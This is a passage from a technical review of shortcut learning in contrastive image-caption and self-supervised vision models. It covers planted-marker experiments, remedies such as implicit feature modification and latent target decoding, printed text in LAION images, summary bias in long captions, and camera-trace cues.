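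The argument therefore depends on the premise that training produces a minimally sufficient representation. Bleeker and colleagues take this premise from Wang and colleagues (2022), who argue that an image encoder learns only from captions and so keeps approximately only the information that images and captions share. But InfoNCE has no term that penalises extra information, as Bleeker and colleagues acknowledge.

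Keeping the information that the theorem predicts will disappear can even lower the loss. In their training, each image appears once per pass with each of its captions. Suppose an encoder has dropped the street, and the batch also contains a photograph of boats and a car on a pier. When the captions mention the street and the pier, the encoder cannot tell which caption belongs to which photograph, and each caption adds $\ln 2=0.69$ to the loss. Keeping the location brings that contribution close to zero.

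More generally, if the similarity scores can take any value, an encoder that ignores streets cannot reach the lowest expected loss, because it cannot estimate co-occurrence correctly. Stuart and Wolf's approximation result implies that, when mutual information is finite, limited capacity need not prevent an encoder from approaching that loss.

An image embedding also has room for details that no caption mentions. If these took up 17% of its squared length, in directions that the captions don't use, its similarities to all captions would shrink by about 9%. Like a modality gap, this amounts to a slightly higher temperature. Radford and colleagues found that linear probes usually beat zero-shot classification, which is consistent with embeddings keeping such details.

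The theorem is therefore unconvincing as a claim about the minimum of the loss, but its conclusion may often be nearly true in practice. Random batches rarely contain two photographs that differ only in whether the car is on a street or a pier, so the encoder rarely needs the location to find a match, and the loss only weakly rewards keeping it. Bleeker and colleagues' experiments with meaningless markers, described in the next section, show that encoders can lose even information that all the captions share. But as they point out, the experiments do not settle how much caption-specific information survives.

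### When training can recover shared content

Stuart and Wolf cite a more hopeful result by Daunhawer and colleagues (2023), who proved that, under certain assumptions, contrastive training on two modalities can recover the hidden variables they share. The clock hands example shows how this result and Robinson and colleagues' Proposition 1 can both be true, even though they seem to conflict.

The optimal encoders in that example lose a feature because a point on a circle is described by a single angle. If the embeddings lay on a sphere instead, a smooth encoder that outputs only the hue would trace a curve and leave almost the whole surface empty, so its embeddings would be far from uniform. A smooth encoder would need both angles to cover the sphere evenly. Smoothness matters because an arbitrary function could spread the values of a single angle over the entire sphere, and Robinson and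 colleagues allow such functions.

A guarantee of this kind needs the embedding to have as many dimensions as the shared content. An embedding with fewer dimensions, such as the circle, loses some of the content, and a smooth encoder cannot evenly cover an embedding space with more. Nobody knows how many dimensions the content shared by web images and their captions has, and CLIP's embedding size of 512 was not chosen by measuring it.

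Captions violate other conditions more clearly. The argument works if both members of a pair determine the same shared content. But the caption "a dog on a sofa" doesn't specify the breed, and the next caption may name the breed and omit the sofa, so no fixed set of features is common to all pairs. Text also consists of discrete words, so a caption cannot vary smoothly with what it describes.

Even if the conditions held, "shared content" would include anything that always agrees between image and caption. In the museum example, a guarantee of recovery covers the accession numbers as well as the paintings. The guarantee also applies only at the exact minimum of the loss, and an encoder that reads 25 bits of the accession number and ignores the painting already has a loss within 0.0007 of zero.

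## What happens when a meaningless marker is planted in the pairs?

Researchers can test whether training leads encoders to rely on something like the museum's accession numbers. They add a meaningless marker to ordinary data, train a model on that data, and test the model on data without markers. Because they choose the marker, they can control how much it reveals about which image and text belong together, which is much harder with the cues already in web data.

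### Digits and random bits in images

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, trained SimCLR on images alone. They pasted a handwritten digit in nine fixed places on each ImageNet photograph before cropping it and changing its colours, so the digit could help match two versions of the same photograph.

When the dataset had only a few distinct digit images, many photographs shared the same one, so it did little to identify a pair. As Chen, Luo and Li added more distinct digit images, linear probes became better at recognising the digit and much worse at recognising the object in the photograph. Changing the batch size made almost no difference. A network trained on the same pictures with ImageNet's class labels kept nearly the same accuracy throughout, presumably because the digits didn't help predict the class.

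A feature doesn't have to be meaningless to crowd out another. In a second experiment, each image showed two digits on a blank canvas 112 pixels wide. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe for the smaller digit:

| Width of the other digit | 20 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
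| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 39.9% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
| Untrained network | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

The probe for the larger digit stayed above 97% in every SimCLR run. SimCLR performed well with eight digits of equal size, so the number of objects was not the problem. The lower temperature delayed the loss of the smaller digit but did not prevent it.

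The third experiment gives each image a random number as its marker. The number's bits are stored as extra channels alongside red, green and blue, and each channel has the same value at every pixel. SimCLR's distortions change only the colour channels, so both versions of an image keep the same bits. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the picture completely. In a batch of 512, an image has only a 1.6% chance of sharing a random 15-bit number with another, so the picture itself can add almost no information for matching the two versions.

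Other contrastive losses, larger batches and a memory of past negatives failed to prevent this. Chen, Luo and Li point out that each additional bit doubles the batch size needed to make the marker insufficient, so 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion. The marker also harmed BYOL, which uses no negatives, in a preliminary test. It did far less harm to a variational autoencoder, which has to reconstruct the image from its representation.

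*Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) describes a similar test on larger image collections, including ImageNet, with a random patch covering one ninth of each picture. Reconstructions from SimCLR's representation showed the patch but not the rest of the picture. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the marker was a random colour in each image. The paper's proposed encoder still recorded the shapes of the clothes, so training without labels can preserve content even when a marker is present.

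### The same number on the image and the caption

Bleeker and colleagues extended the test to captions. They gave every photograph a six-digit number, drew it across the top of the picture in handwritten digits, and added the same digits to the end of all five of its captions. For instance, a caption about a baseball player ended in 1 0 1 9 9 2. They added the numbers after any cropping or other distortion, so every training pair kept its marker.

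The experiments used two models. A small version of CLIP was fine-tuned for five passes through the data, and VSE++, an older and smaller image-caption model, was trained from scratch for 30. Both used the InfoNCE loss. The data came from two sets of captioned photographs, Flickr30k with 31,000 images and COCO with 123,287.

The score is the recall sum, which adds six percentages. Three are the percentages of image queries that return a correct caption in the first 1, 5 and 10 results. The other three are the same measures for finding images from captions, so the maximum is 600.

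On unmarked test data, training with markers lowered CLIP's score from 543.5 to 436.2 on Flickr30k and from 447.5 to 149.4 on COCO. VSE++ fell from 409.0 to 3.4 on Flickr30k and from 363.8 to 0.7 on COCO. Flickr30k's standard test set has 1,000 images with five captions each, so a random ordering would score about 3.2, nearly the same as VSE++.

When the test data also had markers, both models scored a perfect 600. The test photographs were new to them, so the encoders must have learned to read the digits. CLIP's score without markers was lower than before fine-tuning, so the five passes had damaged an ability it already had.

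#### What the controls rule out

Retrieval might also drop because the digits cover an important part of the photograph or confuse the text encoder, or because models trained on marked data do badly on unmarked data. To test these explanations, Bleeker and colleagues trained models with numbers on only the images or only the captions, and tested them without numbers. On the marked side, the digits took up as much of the picture or caption as before, and the change between training and testing was the same, but the models could no longer use the marker to match images with captions.

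CLIP's scores did not fall in either case. VSE++'s scores fell slightly when only the captions had numbers, mainly on COCO, but far less than when both the images and the captions had them, which made its scores collapse.

Marking only the images or only the captions doesn't show whether digits on both sides do harm even when they carry no information. Bleeker and colleagues tested this on CLIP by putting the same number on every image and caption, and the scores did not change. The damage therefore depends on the number being useful for matching.

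They also varied how useful the marker was by drawing each pair's number at random from about $2^n$ possibilities, where $n$ is the number of bits. With more bits, scores fell on unmarked data and rose on marked data. The loss may explain why the effect is gradual. In a batch of 128 pairs, a model that reads only the marker has a loss of $\ln 128=4.85$ with zero bits. With 3 bits, about 16 other pairs share each number and the loss is 2.8, so content is still very useful for telling them apart. With 10 bits, the loss is only 0.08.

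Bleeker and colleagues conclude that VSE++ learned nothing about the pairs except the markers, but they measured only retrieval. A score at chance shows only that content no longer affects which caption ranks first. The image encoder might still record some content that the caption encoder fails to match, and a linear probe on the image embeddings could check this.

### Implicit feature modification

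Once a marker is enough to tell the pairs in a batch apart, the gradient is close to zero. Robinson and colleagues designed implicit feature modification to make the task harder again.

Take an image embedding $x$, its own caption $y_+$ and the wrong captions $y_j$. Before computing the loss, an imaginary adversary may move each caption embedding by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$, and it chooses the moves that make the loss as large as possible. Finding such moves usually takes many steps of optimisation, but here there is an exact answer:

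1. The loss depends on the captions only through their dot products with $x$. A move $\delta$ changes a dot product by $x\cdot\delta$.
2. Since $x$ has length one, $x\cdot\delta$ lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. It reaches these limits when $\delta=-\varepsilon x$ and $\delta=\varepsilon x$.
3. The loss rises when the true caption becomes less similar to the image and when any wrong caption becomes more similar. The worst moves are therefore $-\varepsilon x$ for the true caption and $+\varepsilon x$ for every wrong one.

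The matched similarity falls by $\varepsilon$ and all the others rise by $\varepsilon$, which gives

$$\ell_\varepsilon=-\log\frac{e^{(x\cdot y_+-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(x\cdot y_+-\varepsilon)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{(x\cdot y_j+\varepsilon)/\tau}}=\log\Big(1+e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}\sum_j e^{(x\cdot y_j-x\cdot y_+)/\tau}\Big)$$

Each wrong caption now counts $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$ times as much as before. Training minimises the average of this loss and the ordinary one, with almost no extra computation.

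Suppose the temperature is 0.01 and the nearest wrong caption scores 0.15 below the right one. The ordinary loss is about $3\times10^{-7}$, which leaves the encoders almost nothing to learn from. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the modified loss is 5.0, which again pushes the encoders strongly to widen the gap.

In Robinson and colleagues' image-only experiments, this helped without the trade-offs that come from changing the temperature. On Trifeature, linear probes for colour, shape and texture all improved at each of three temperatures. On ImageNet-100, MoCo-v2, a contrastive method similar to SimCLR, improved only slightly, from 80.4% to 81.1% with the best $\varepsilon$. On lung scans, the share of variance explained for one measure of breathing capacity rose from 0.566 to 0.615, but predictions of several other outcomes hardly changed.

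The derivation also shows that the modified loss requires a larger lead regardless of which feature provides it, because the adversary moves every wrong caption by the same amount. A model can therefore still rely on the marker. If it uses the marker to give the right caption a similarity of 1 and the wrong ones 0, setting $\varepsilon=0.1$ only reduces the lead from 1 to 0.8, and the loss is still practically zero at CLIP's temperature.

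### Latent target decoding

Another approach is to require an embedding to keep its input's content even when that content doesn't help with matching. Chen, Luo and Li's variational autoencoder had this requirement, which may be why the random bits harmed it so little.

In *Reducing Predictive Feature Suppression in Resource-Constrained Contrastive Image-Caption Retrieval*, Bleeker, Yates and de Rijke (2022) apply the idea to captions. They pass the caption's embedding through a small extra network, the decoder, and train its output to match the vector that Sentence-BERT produces for the same caption. Sentence-BERT is a language model pretrained to represent the meaning of sentences. If the embedding recorded only the marker, the decoder could not recover the caption's meaning.

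Having the decoder reproduce the caption word by word would be a weaker check, because it could predict many words from the ones before them.

The simplest way to use the reconstruction error is to add it to the contrastive loss. The alternative is to set a limit $\eta$ on the error and let training adjust the weight $\lambda$:

$$L=L_{\text{InfoNCE}}+\lambda\left(\frac{L_{\text{recon}}}{\eta}-1\right)$$

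While the error exceeds $\eta$, the bracket is positive and training raises $\lambda$. Once the error falls below $\eta$, $\lambda$ falls too, and the contrastive loss comes to dominate. In the 2022 experiments, only the version with a limit reduced feature suppression. When Bleeker and colleagues later tested planted markers, the version with a limit worked best for VSE++, but simple addition worked best for CLIP.

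The method does not directly constrain the image encoder. Bleeker, Yates and de Rijke argue that the image encoder will still learn to represent whatever the caption embeddings contain, because it has to match them. With a perfect marker, this pressure may be weak. Even if each caption embedding contains both the marker and the content, an image encoder that represents only the marker can still rank the right caption first.

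### How much each method recovers

Bleeker and colleagues tested both remedies on models trained with markers. These are recall sums on unmarked test data:

| | Trained without markers | Trained with markers | With implicit feature modification | With latent target decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 495.2 | 463.6 |
| CLIP, COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 235.5 | 223.4 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 274.6 |
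| VSE++, COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 71.3 |

For CLIP on Flickr30k, implicit feature modification recovered about 55% of the lost performance and latent target decoding about 26%. On COCO, each recovered about a quarter, and the difference between them is too small to mean much given the variation between runs.

For VSE++, implicit feature modification recovered none of the performance lost when the marker was added, while latent target decoding recovered two thirds of it on Flickr30k but only a fifth on COCO.

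The two models' starting points may explain the contrast. CLIP begins fine-tuning with good content features, so requiring a larger lead rewards continued use of them. VSE++ has to learn to match content from scratch, and the marker is an easier way to widen the lead. Latent target decoding directly trains VSE++'s caption encoder to represent content.

Latent target decoding also gives VSE++ access to Sentence-BERT's knowledge of language, which may help regardless of any shortcut. When the training data had no markers, it still raised VSE++'s score from 409.0 to 419.6 on Flickr30k and from 363.8 to 370.5 on COCO. Those gains could come from reducing natural shortcuts or from Sentence-BERT's knowledge of language. CLIP's scores on unmarked data hardly changed.

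### Watermarks on chest X-rays

*Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (Palepu and Beam, 2022) seems to conclude the opposite, that training on images and text protects against markers. It compares a CLIP-style model with an ordinary classifier on chest X-rays.

Each of five conditions, such as fluid around the lungs, had its own symbol. Of the training X-rays, 81% had the symbols for the conditions the patient had, 9% had the symbols for the conditions the patient did not have, and 10% had none. The written reports contained no symbols. The classifier learned to predict the five conditions directly, while the CLIP-style model learned to match X-rays to reports.

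Both models were then trained further on a small set of X-rays without symbols. The table shows the probability that a model ranks a diseased X-ray above a healthy one, averaged over the five conditions. Guessing would give 0.5.

| | No symbols | Symbols on diseased X-rays | Symbols on healthy X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, before further training | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| CLIP-style model, before further training | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
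| Classifier, after further training | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| CLIP-style model, after further training | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

Before the further training, the CLIP-style model also relied heavily on the symbols. Its score of 0.165 means that it usually ranked a healthy X-ray with a symbol above a diseased one without. It gained its large advantage over the classifier only after that training, when its score reached 0.648 and the classifier's remained near zero.

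Part of that advantage may come from how Palepu and Beam further trained the models. The CLIP-style model got a new output layer, which learned only from clean X-rays, but the classifier kept its old output layer, which had already learned from the symbols. Giving the classifier a new output layer too would have made the comparison fairer.

The marker also differs greatly from Bleeker and colleagues' numbers because it indicates a diagnosis, which many patients share, rather than a particular pair. Five symbols allow at most 32 combinations, or 5 bits, and some combinations are much more common than others, so the CLIP-style model has to use other details of the X-ray to tell apart patients with the same symbols. The classifier, by contrast, can get nearly everything it has to predict from the symbols. Palepu and Beam also froze all but the last layer of the text encoder, so it could adapt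 little to the symbols.

The comparison shows that reports can be a better training target than five yes-or-no labels. This does not conflict with the finding that contrastive training discards content when a marker identifies the pair. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also reports that language helps on datasets with built-in false associations, such as one that links bird species to backgrounds, but it uses language to supplement supervised training.

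### Separating shared from private information

Several newer methods divide a representation into a part for what the two modalities share and a part for what only one of them contains. *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026) gives the usual motivation. If an image consists of shared content $S$ and private content $U_1$, and a text of $S$ and independent private content $U_2$, their mutual information is

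$$I(S,U_1;\,S,U_2)=H(S)$$

where $H(S)$ is the amount of information in the shared content. Private content adds nothing, so an objective based on mutual information has no reason to keep it. But this alone does not prove that private content disappears.

*Can multimodal representation learning by alignment preserve modality-specific information?* (2025) proves that alignment makes linear models lose modality-specific information. The proof treats alignment as predicting one representation from the other, which the paper acknowledges is different from standard contrastive training.

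*IndiSeek learns information-guided disentangled representations* (2025) trains the shared part of the representation with CLIP's loss. It then trains a private part to be independent of the shared one, while a decoder reconstructs the input from both parts. Another method, DisentangledSSL, adds a penalty to the contrastive loss for any private information in the shared part. *Disentangled Shared Representations Improve Morpho-Transcriptomic Integration* (2026) applies DisentangledSSL to tissue images and gene activity measurements.

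A planted number is a problem for both designs because it appears in both the image and the caption, which makes it shared information. DisentangledSSL's penalty does not apply to it. In IndiSeek, training with the CLIP loss could leave only the number in the shared part, and the reconstruction term would then push the photograph's content into the private part. A classifier that uses both parts could still use that content, but a search that compares only the shared parts would fail.

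Training on several captions at once has a similar limitation. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) uses a weighted sum of two contrastive losses, one for a long caption and one for a short caption of the same image:

$$L=\lambda L_{\text{short}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{long}}$$

When an image has two captions, its embedding has to match both, so training can reward the model for keeping details that appear in only one of them. But if the same number were added to the image and to the end of both captions, reading that number would bring the losses for both captions close to zero.

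### How far the results generalise

These markers are about as easy for a model to exploit as a shortcut can be. In Bleeker and colleagues' main experiment, every pair has a number, the number is never wrong, and no other photograph has the same one. They acknowledge that they tested only two models, one loss and two datasets, and that the numbers are unrelated to what the pictures show. Chen, Luo and Li likewise describe many of their images as not fully realistic.

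Flickr30k also has less than one image for every 10,000 of the 400 million pairs in CLIP's original training set. Fine-tuning on it shows that a marker can displace features CLIP already has, but not how quickly this would happen in training on 400 million varied pairs. More data would not necessarily help if the marker always identified the correct match, and CLIP's drop was larger on COCO than on the smaller Flickr30k.

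Neither Chen, Luo and Li nor Bleeker and colleagues varied the share of marked pairs, which could matter more than anything else. Suppose half the pairs in a CLIP batch of 32,768 have unique numbers, and a model uses only those numbers. It matches the marked half perfectly but has to guess among the other 16,384 pairs, each with a loss of $\ln 16{,}384=9.7$. The average loss over the batch is 4.85, so learning content would still lower it a great deal. If 99% of pairs had numbers, the average would be only 0.06. A marker on a small fraction of the data should therefore do much less damage than these experiments suggest, except perhaps on the marked pictures.

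## Which accidental cues do models use in web data, and does removing them help?

Web data contains many cues that work like planted markers, but less reliably. A picture of a book cover shows the title that its caption repeats. Long captions tend to open with a one-sentence summary. Photographers tend to use long lenses at football matches. Each cue helps match only some pairs. Several also carry information that some users want, so removing them may help one user and harm another.

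### Two cues from image-only training

Researchers encountered accidental cues years before CLIP. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) trained a network to predict which of eight positions one square patch of a photograph had relative to another. They hoped the task would teach the network to recognise objects, because a network that recognises a cat's ear and mouth can tell which goes above the other. Lines running from one patch into the next would also reveal the answer, so they left a gap of half a patch between the two and shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels.

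The network also used a cue from the camera lens, which bends different colours by slightly different amounts. In some cameras, the green part of the picture comes out slightly smaller than the red and blue parts, leaving coloured fringes that vary with a patch's position in the frame. A network that can locate both patches from these fringes can work out their relative position without recognising anything in them. Doersch and colleagues noticed this because patches with similar features often came from the same place in their photographs, whatever the patches showed.

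To confirm it, they trained a network to predict a patch's position directly. On the 10% of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, against 0.371 for always guessing the centre. They then removed the green-magenta component of every pixel. For example, a greenish pixel with red, green and blue values of 100, 160 and 100 becomes grey, with all three values at 120. The error rose to 0.321. The remaining advantage over guessing the centre may come from measuring only the images where the network did best, or from ordinary content such as sky, which is usually near the top.

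The other remedy kept one colour channel and replaced the other two with faint noise. Networks pretrained with the two remedies reached a mean average precision of 45.7 and 46.3 in object detection, against 39.8 for a network that started from random weights. This shows that the pretraining helped, but it does not isolate the effect of removing the fringes. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) blurs the colour information instead, and notes that fringes vary between lenses, which makes them an imperfect cue.

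SimCLR had a simpler problem with colour. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, even if one shows a dog's head and the other its tail. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, the paper that introduced SimCLR, found that a histogram of pixel intensities was enough to tell images apart. They conjectured that networks match crops this way, and changed each crop's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue at random to prevent it. Stronger changes helped SimCLR but slightly harmed a network trained with class labels:

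| Strength of the colour changes | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ImageNet linear probe | 59.6% | 61.0% | 62.6% | 63.2% |
| Supervised network, ImageNet | 77.0% | 76.7% | 76.5% | 75.7% |

The supervised results suggest that the colour changes destroy some useful information. SimCLR still improved, which fits the conjecture that it had been using colour as an easy way to match crops. But weakening one cue is not enough to produce good features. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites a comparison from the SimCLR paper in which a linear probe reached 56.3% with cropping and colour changes together, but only 18.8% with colour changes alone.

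Two crops of a photograph are still a valid pair after a colour change, but an image may no longer match its caption. For example, turning a car blue makes the caption "a red car" false. Much of the work on image-text cues therefore filters the data or edits the captions.

### Text in the picture

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran a text-recognition program on LAION-2B, a public collection of about 2 billion image-caption pairs from the web, and found text in 54.6% of the images. In a third of all pairs, at least one printed word also appeared in the caption. Such words made up about 15% of the words in captions, or 30% when near matches were counted to allow for recognition errors. Maini and colleagues, who developed the T-MARS filtering method, had earlier checked 500 samples by hand and, according to Lin and colleagues, found that about 40%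 of the text in LAION's images closely matched the caption.

A title printed in an image can identify a pair as well as an accession number can, but two thirds of the captions repeat no word printed in their image. A model that used only printed text would have an average loss of 6.65 in a CLIP-sized batch even if it matched the other third perfectly, so the rest of the images' content is still well worth learning.

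#### Erasing the text

To measure how much CLIP relies on printed words, Lin and colleagues erased them and filled the holes from the surrounding pixels. As a control, they erased areas of the same kind whose positions came from other images' text. The table shows the average cosine similarity between images with text and their captions, according to OpenAI's CLIP:

| Change to the image | Similarity to the caption |
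|---|---|
| None | 0.336 |
| Erase the words that the caption repeats | 0.299 |
| Control for those words | 0.334 |
| Erase all text | 0.297 |
| Control for all text | 0.326 |

Erasing the repeated words lowered image-caption similarity by about 0.035 more than the control did. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, that difference cuts the caption's weight in the softmax by a factor of about 32. The size of the lettering mattered little, and even small text could dominate the score. Some images became more similar to their captions after the erasure because their text was unrelated to the caption, such as a name printed on a handbag.

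#### Why filtering by CLIP score favours text

LAION-2B contains only web image-caption pairs to which OpenAI's CLIP gave a similarity of at least 0.28. If words printed in an image raise this similarity, the filter favours pairs whose captions repeat them. CC12M, which was filtered with rules instead of CLIP, has text in 37% of its images, and only 6% of its caption words also appear in the picture. But the two collections differ in other ways, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

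A more direct test sorted LAION-2B's pairs by how far the similarity fell when all text was erased. Lin and colleagues took 3 million pairs from each range and trained a new CLIP model on each subset, with a ResNet-50 as the image encoder:

| Fall in similarity after erasing text | Average similarity before erasing | New model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 (similarity rose) | 0.319 | 18.1% |
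| 0 or more | 0.339 | 12.6% |
| 0.1 or more | 0.351 | 4.1% |
| 0.2 or more | 0.360 | 1.7% |
| 0.3 or more | 0.376 | 0.9% |

The subset with the highest CLIP score produced the worst model. The bias can also grow from one model to the next. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, was trained on LAION-2B, which OpenAI's CLIP had filtered. The average similarity between a word and a picture of that word written on a blank background was 0.317 for CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP.

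#### Filtering the text out

Removing images that contain text improved accuracy when the training subsets were the same size. A ResNet-50 trained on 12 million pairs reached a zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet of 36.0% with a random subset, 40.9% with only images without text and 12.9% with only images with text. The average over 38 tasks changed less, from 35.4% with the random subset to 37.2% with only images without text.

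Text in training images does little harm if the captions don't repeat it. In a smaller comparison with 3 million pairs, a model trained only on images containing text that shared no words with their captions reached 19.3% accuracy, close to the 20.4% for a random subset. When every caption word also appeared in the image, accuracy was 1.2%.

Lin and colleagues attribute this damage to the shortcut. But a caption that is only a book's title contains little information about how anything looks, so such pairs might be poor training data even if the model couldn't read the text in the images. Training on the same pairs with that text erased would help separate the two explanations.

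They also built a larger filtered collection of 107 million pairs with no detected text and trained a model on it from scratch. The model's similarity between words and pictures of those words was 0.163, about half of CLIP's. Its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, against 63.3% for CLIP, which was trained on almost four times as many pairs. Without a model trained on a random collection of the same size to compare against, it is unclear whether filtering helped or hurt at that scale.

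#### When reading is the point

Someone who searches for a street sign, a brand or a slogan wants a model that can read. Lin and colleagues tested this with BLIP, a model that learns to write captions as well as to match them. They trained it on 3 million pairs and then fine-tuned it for each task:

| Training images | Questions about text (TextVQA) | Captions for pictures with text (TextCaps), right one first | Ordinary questions (VQAv2) | Ordinary captions (COCO), right one first |
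|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.4% | 72.5% | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Only with text | 19.1% | 81.4% | 68.9% | 58.5% |
| None with text | 13.7% | 48.7% | 71.2% | 66.5% |

Removing images with text raised the COCO score by one point but lowered the TextCaps score by almost 24. A less strict filter keeps images with text and drops only those whose captions repeat it, but BLIP trained on such images still reached only 54.6% on TextCaps and 14.0% on TextVQA. Models learn the shortcut and learn to read from largely the same pairs, so a developer has to decide how many of them to keep.

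Training on a larger share of pairs whose similarity depends on text in the image does not always help, even on tasks that require reading. When Lin and colleagues trained BLIP only on pairs whose image-caption similarity fell by 0.3 or more after they erased the text from the image, it scored 70.2% on TextCaps, lower than when they trained it on random pairs.

### The opening sentence of a caption

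CLIP's text encoder accepts only 77 tokens, which is three or four sentences. Long-CLIP is a later variant that accepts 248 tokens and was fine-tuned on about 1.2 million images with paragraph-length captions. People and language models usually begin captions this long with a summary, such as "three giraffes in an enclosure at a zoo", and then add details.

*CLIP Is Shortsighted* argues that the opening summary sentence of a long caption is a shortcut. Long-CLIP trains on a short and a long caption for each image. The short caption is the summary, and the long one begins with it, so a model that reads only the first sentence can do well on both. Adding correct details after the summary slightly lowered Long-CLIP's average image-text similarity, from 0.320 for the summary alone to 0.308 for the full caption.

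The paper tested Long-CLIP on DOCCI, a set of photographs with long captions written by people. When the first and fourth sentences of the captions were swapped, accuracy at finding the right image from its caption fell by 9.7 points. Removing the first sentence lowered accuracy by 17.1 points. The swap is better evidence of bias because it keeps all the words. Removing the opening summary also removes information, so even an ideal encoder would lose some accuracy.

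Some of this bias predates Long-CLIP. In another test, the researchers kept only the first two sentences of each DOCCI caption and put one to five copies of "This is a photo." in front of them. The captions still fit within the models' length limits, but retrieval got worse for CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and its successor SigLIP2. One or two copies caused a large drop for both SigLIP models. All four models had been trained mostly on single sentences, so the later positions in their text encoders were rarely used in training.

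#### Dropping, sampling and padding

The proposed remedy, DeBias-CLIP, leaves the long caption as it is and changes the short one in three ways:

1. It drops the summary sentence.
2. It draws a random number of the remaining sentences, in random order.
3. It moves some of the empty padding tokens from the end of the text to the beginning, so that the words occupy later positions.

The table adds the changes one at a time. It gives the percentage of captions for which the model ranked the right image first. COCO and Flickr30k have short captions, and Urban1k and DOCCI have long ones.

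| Training | COCO | Flickr30k | Urban1k | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-CLIP, three passes | 40.6 | 33.9 | 82.7 | 75.2 |
| Drop the summary | 42.2 | 35.7 | 92.6 | 80.9 |
| Also sample sentences | 41.9 | 35.8 | 92.5 | 80.8 |
| Also add padding | 43.0 | 36.6 | 93.0 | 79.7 |

Dropping the summary accounts for nearly all the improvement on long captions. Sampling alone added nothing, and padding gained about one point on short captions but lost one on DOCCI. Performance was best when the short caption counted for 10% to 25% of the total loss, and got worse above that.

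The model still depends on word position. When it is fine-tuned from OpenAI's CLIP, swapping the first and fourth sentences now lowers the score by 3.5 points instead of 9.7. The drop is 6.1 points when starting from SigLIP and 6.5 from SigLIP2, perhaps because fine-tuning on 1.2 million images cannot undo what these models learned from billions.

The summary may not be the only reason that long captions train poorly. In *CLIPS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models on machine-written captions together with the original web captions. Shortening the machine-written captions from 128 tokens improved retrieval on COCO, and the best length was usually 32 tokens, or one to two sentences. The best ways to shorten them were picking sentences at random and taking a random block of consecutive words. Keeping only the beginning also beat keeping the whole caption, even though a summary would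 be at the beginning. COCO's captions are short, which may favour models trained on short text.

Liu and colleagues used the discarded sentences by adding a decoder that generates the full machine-written caption from the image and the web caption. Like latent target decoding, this rewards the model for keeping details that aren't needed to minimize the contrastive loss.

An opening summary is a much less harmful shortcut than a printed number because it accurately describes the picture. A model that uses only the summary still learns about giraffes and zoos, and it fails only when a search depends on a detail that comes after it.

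### Camera and compression traces

JPEG compression, resizing and sharpening leave faint patterns in the pixels that people can't see, and so do the camera and its settings. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) argues that encoders pick up these traces because they correlate with what a picture shows. In web data, pictures with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Wedding photos differ from eyewear photos in aperture, and bird photos differ from kitchen photos in exposure time.

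Unlike an accession number, the visual trace of a camera's lens or exposure time appears only in the image. An image encoder that detects a long lens can lower the loss by moving the image's embedding slightly closer to those of captions about sport. The gain should be small if the encoder already recognises the players. The encoder may still learn the cue early in training, when simple pixel patterns are easier to learn than objects.

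#### How to measure the effect

Stojnić and colleagues use three measures. One is how well a linear probe can predict the camera or processing settings. Another is ordinary recognition, in which each ImageNet picture gets the class of its nearest neighbours.

The third, distraction, shows whether the traces interfere with recognition. For compression, the tester classifies each picture twice by its nearest neighbours. In one run, examples of the right class have the same compression as the picture and all other examples have a different one. In the other run this is reversed. The distraction score is the difference in accuracy:

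$$\Delta=\left|A_{\text{right class shares the trace}}-A_{\text{wrong classes share the trace}}\right|$$

An encoder unaffected by compression scores zero. For cameras, the task is to find a matching picture taken with another type of device, such as a digital camera instead of a phone. The score compares the success rate when the wrong candidates come from the same type of device as the query with the rate when they come from a different type.

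#### Three subsets of LAION

About 40 million images in Re-LAION-2B, a cleaned version of LAION-2B, still include a record of their camera settings. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for the strongest possible, to measure how strongly topic and settings are associated. They then built three subsets of 6.4 million images each. Cramér's V was 0.255 in a random sample, 0.396 in a subset that kept only the 40 most common topics for each combination of settings, and 0.166 in a subset that evened out the topics within each combination.

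They trained a model with CLIP's loss on each subset. When the association was stronger, the camera tended to distract the model more, and the model was worse at recognising ImageNet classes. The pattern was similar for three kinds of image encoder. There was no clear trend in how well a classifier could predict the settings.

This is direct evidence that CLIP-style training uses camera traces, but the recognition result has another possible explanation. Evening out the topics also gives the model a more balanced mix of subjects, which could improve recognition regardless of the cameras used. Stojnić and colleagues report that common topics stayed common in all three subsets, which limits this effect but doesn't rule it out. Their batches held only 320 pairs, about a hundredth of CLIP's, so the strength of the effect in a full-scale model is unknown.

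#### Varying the strength of the cue

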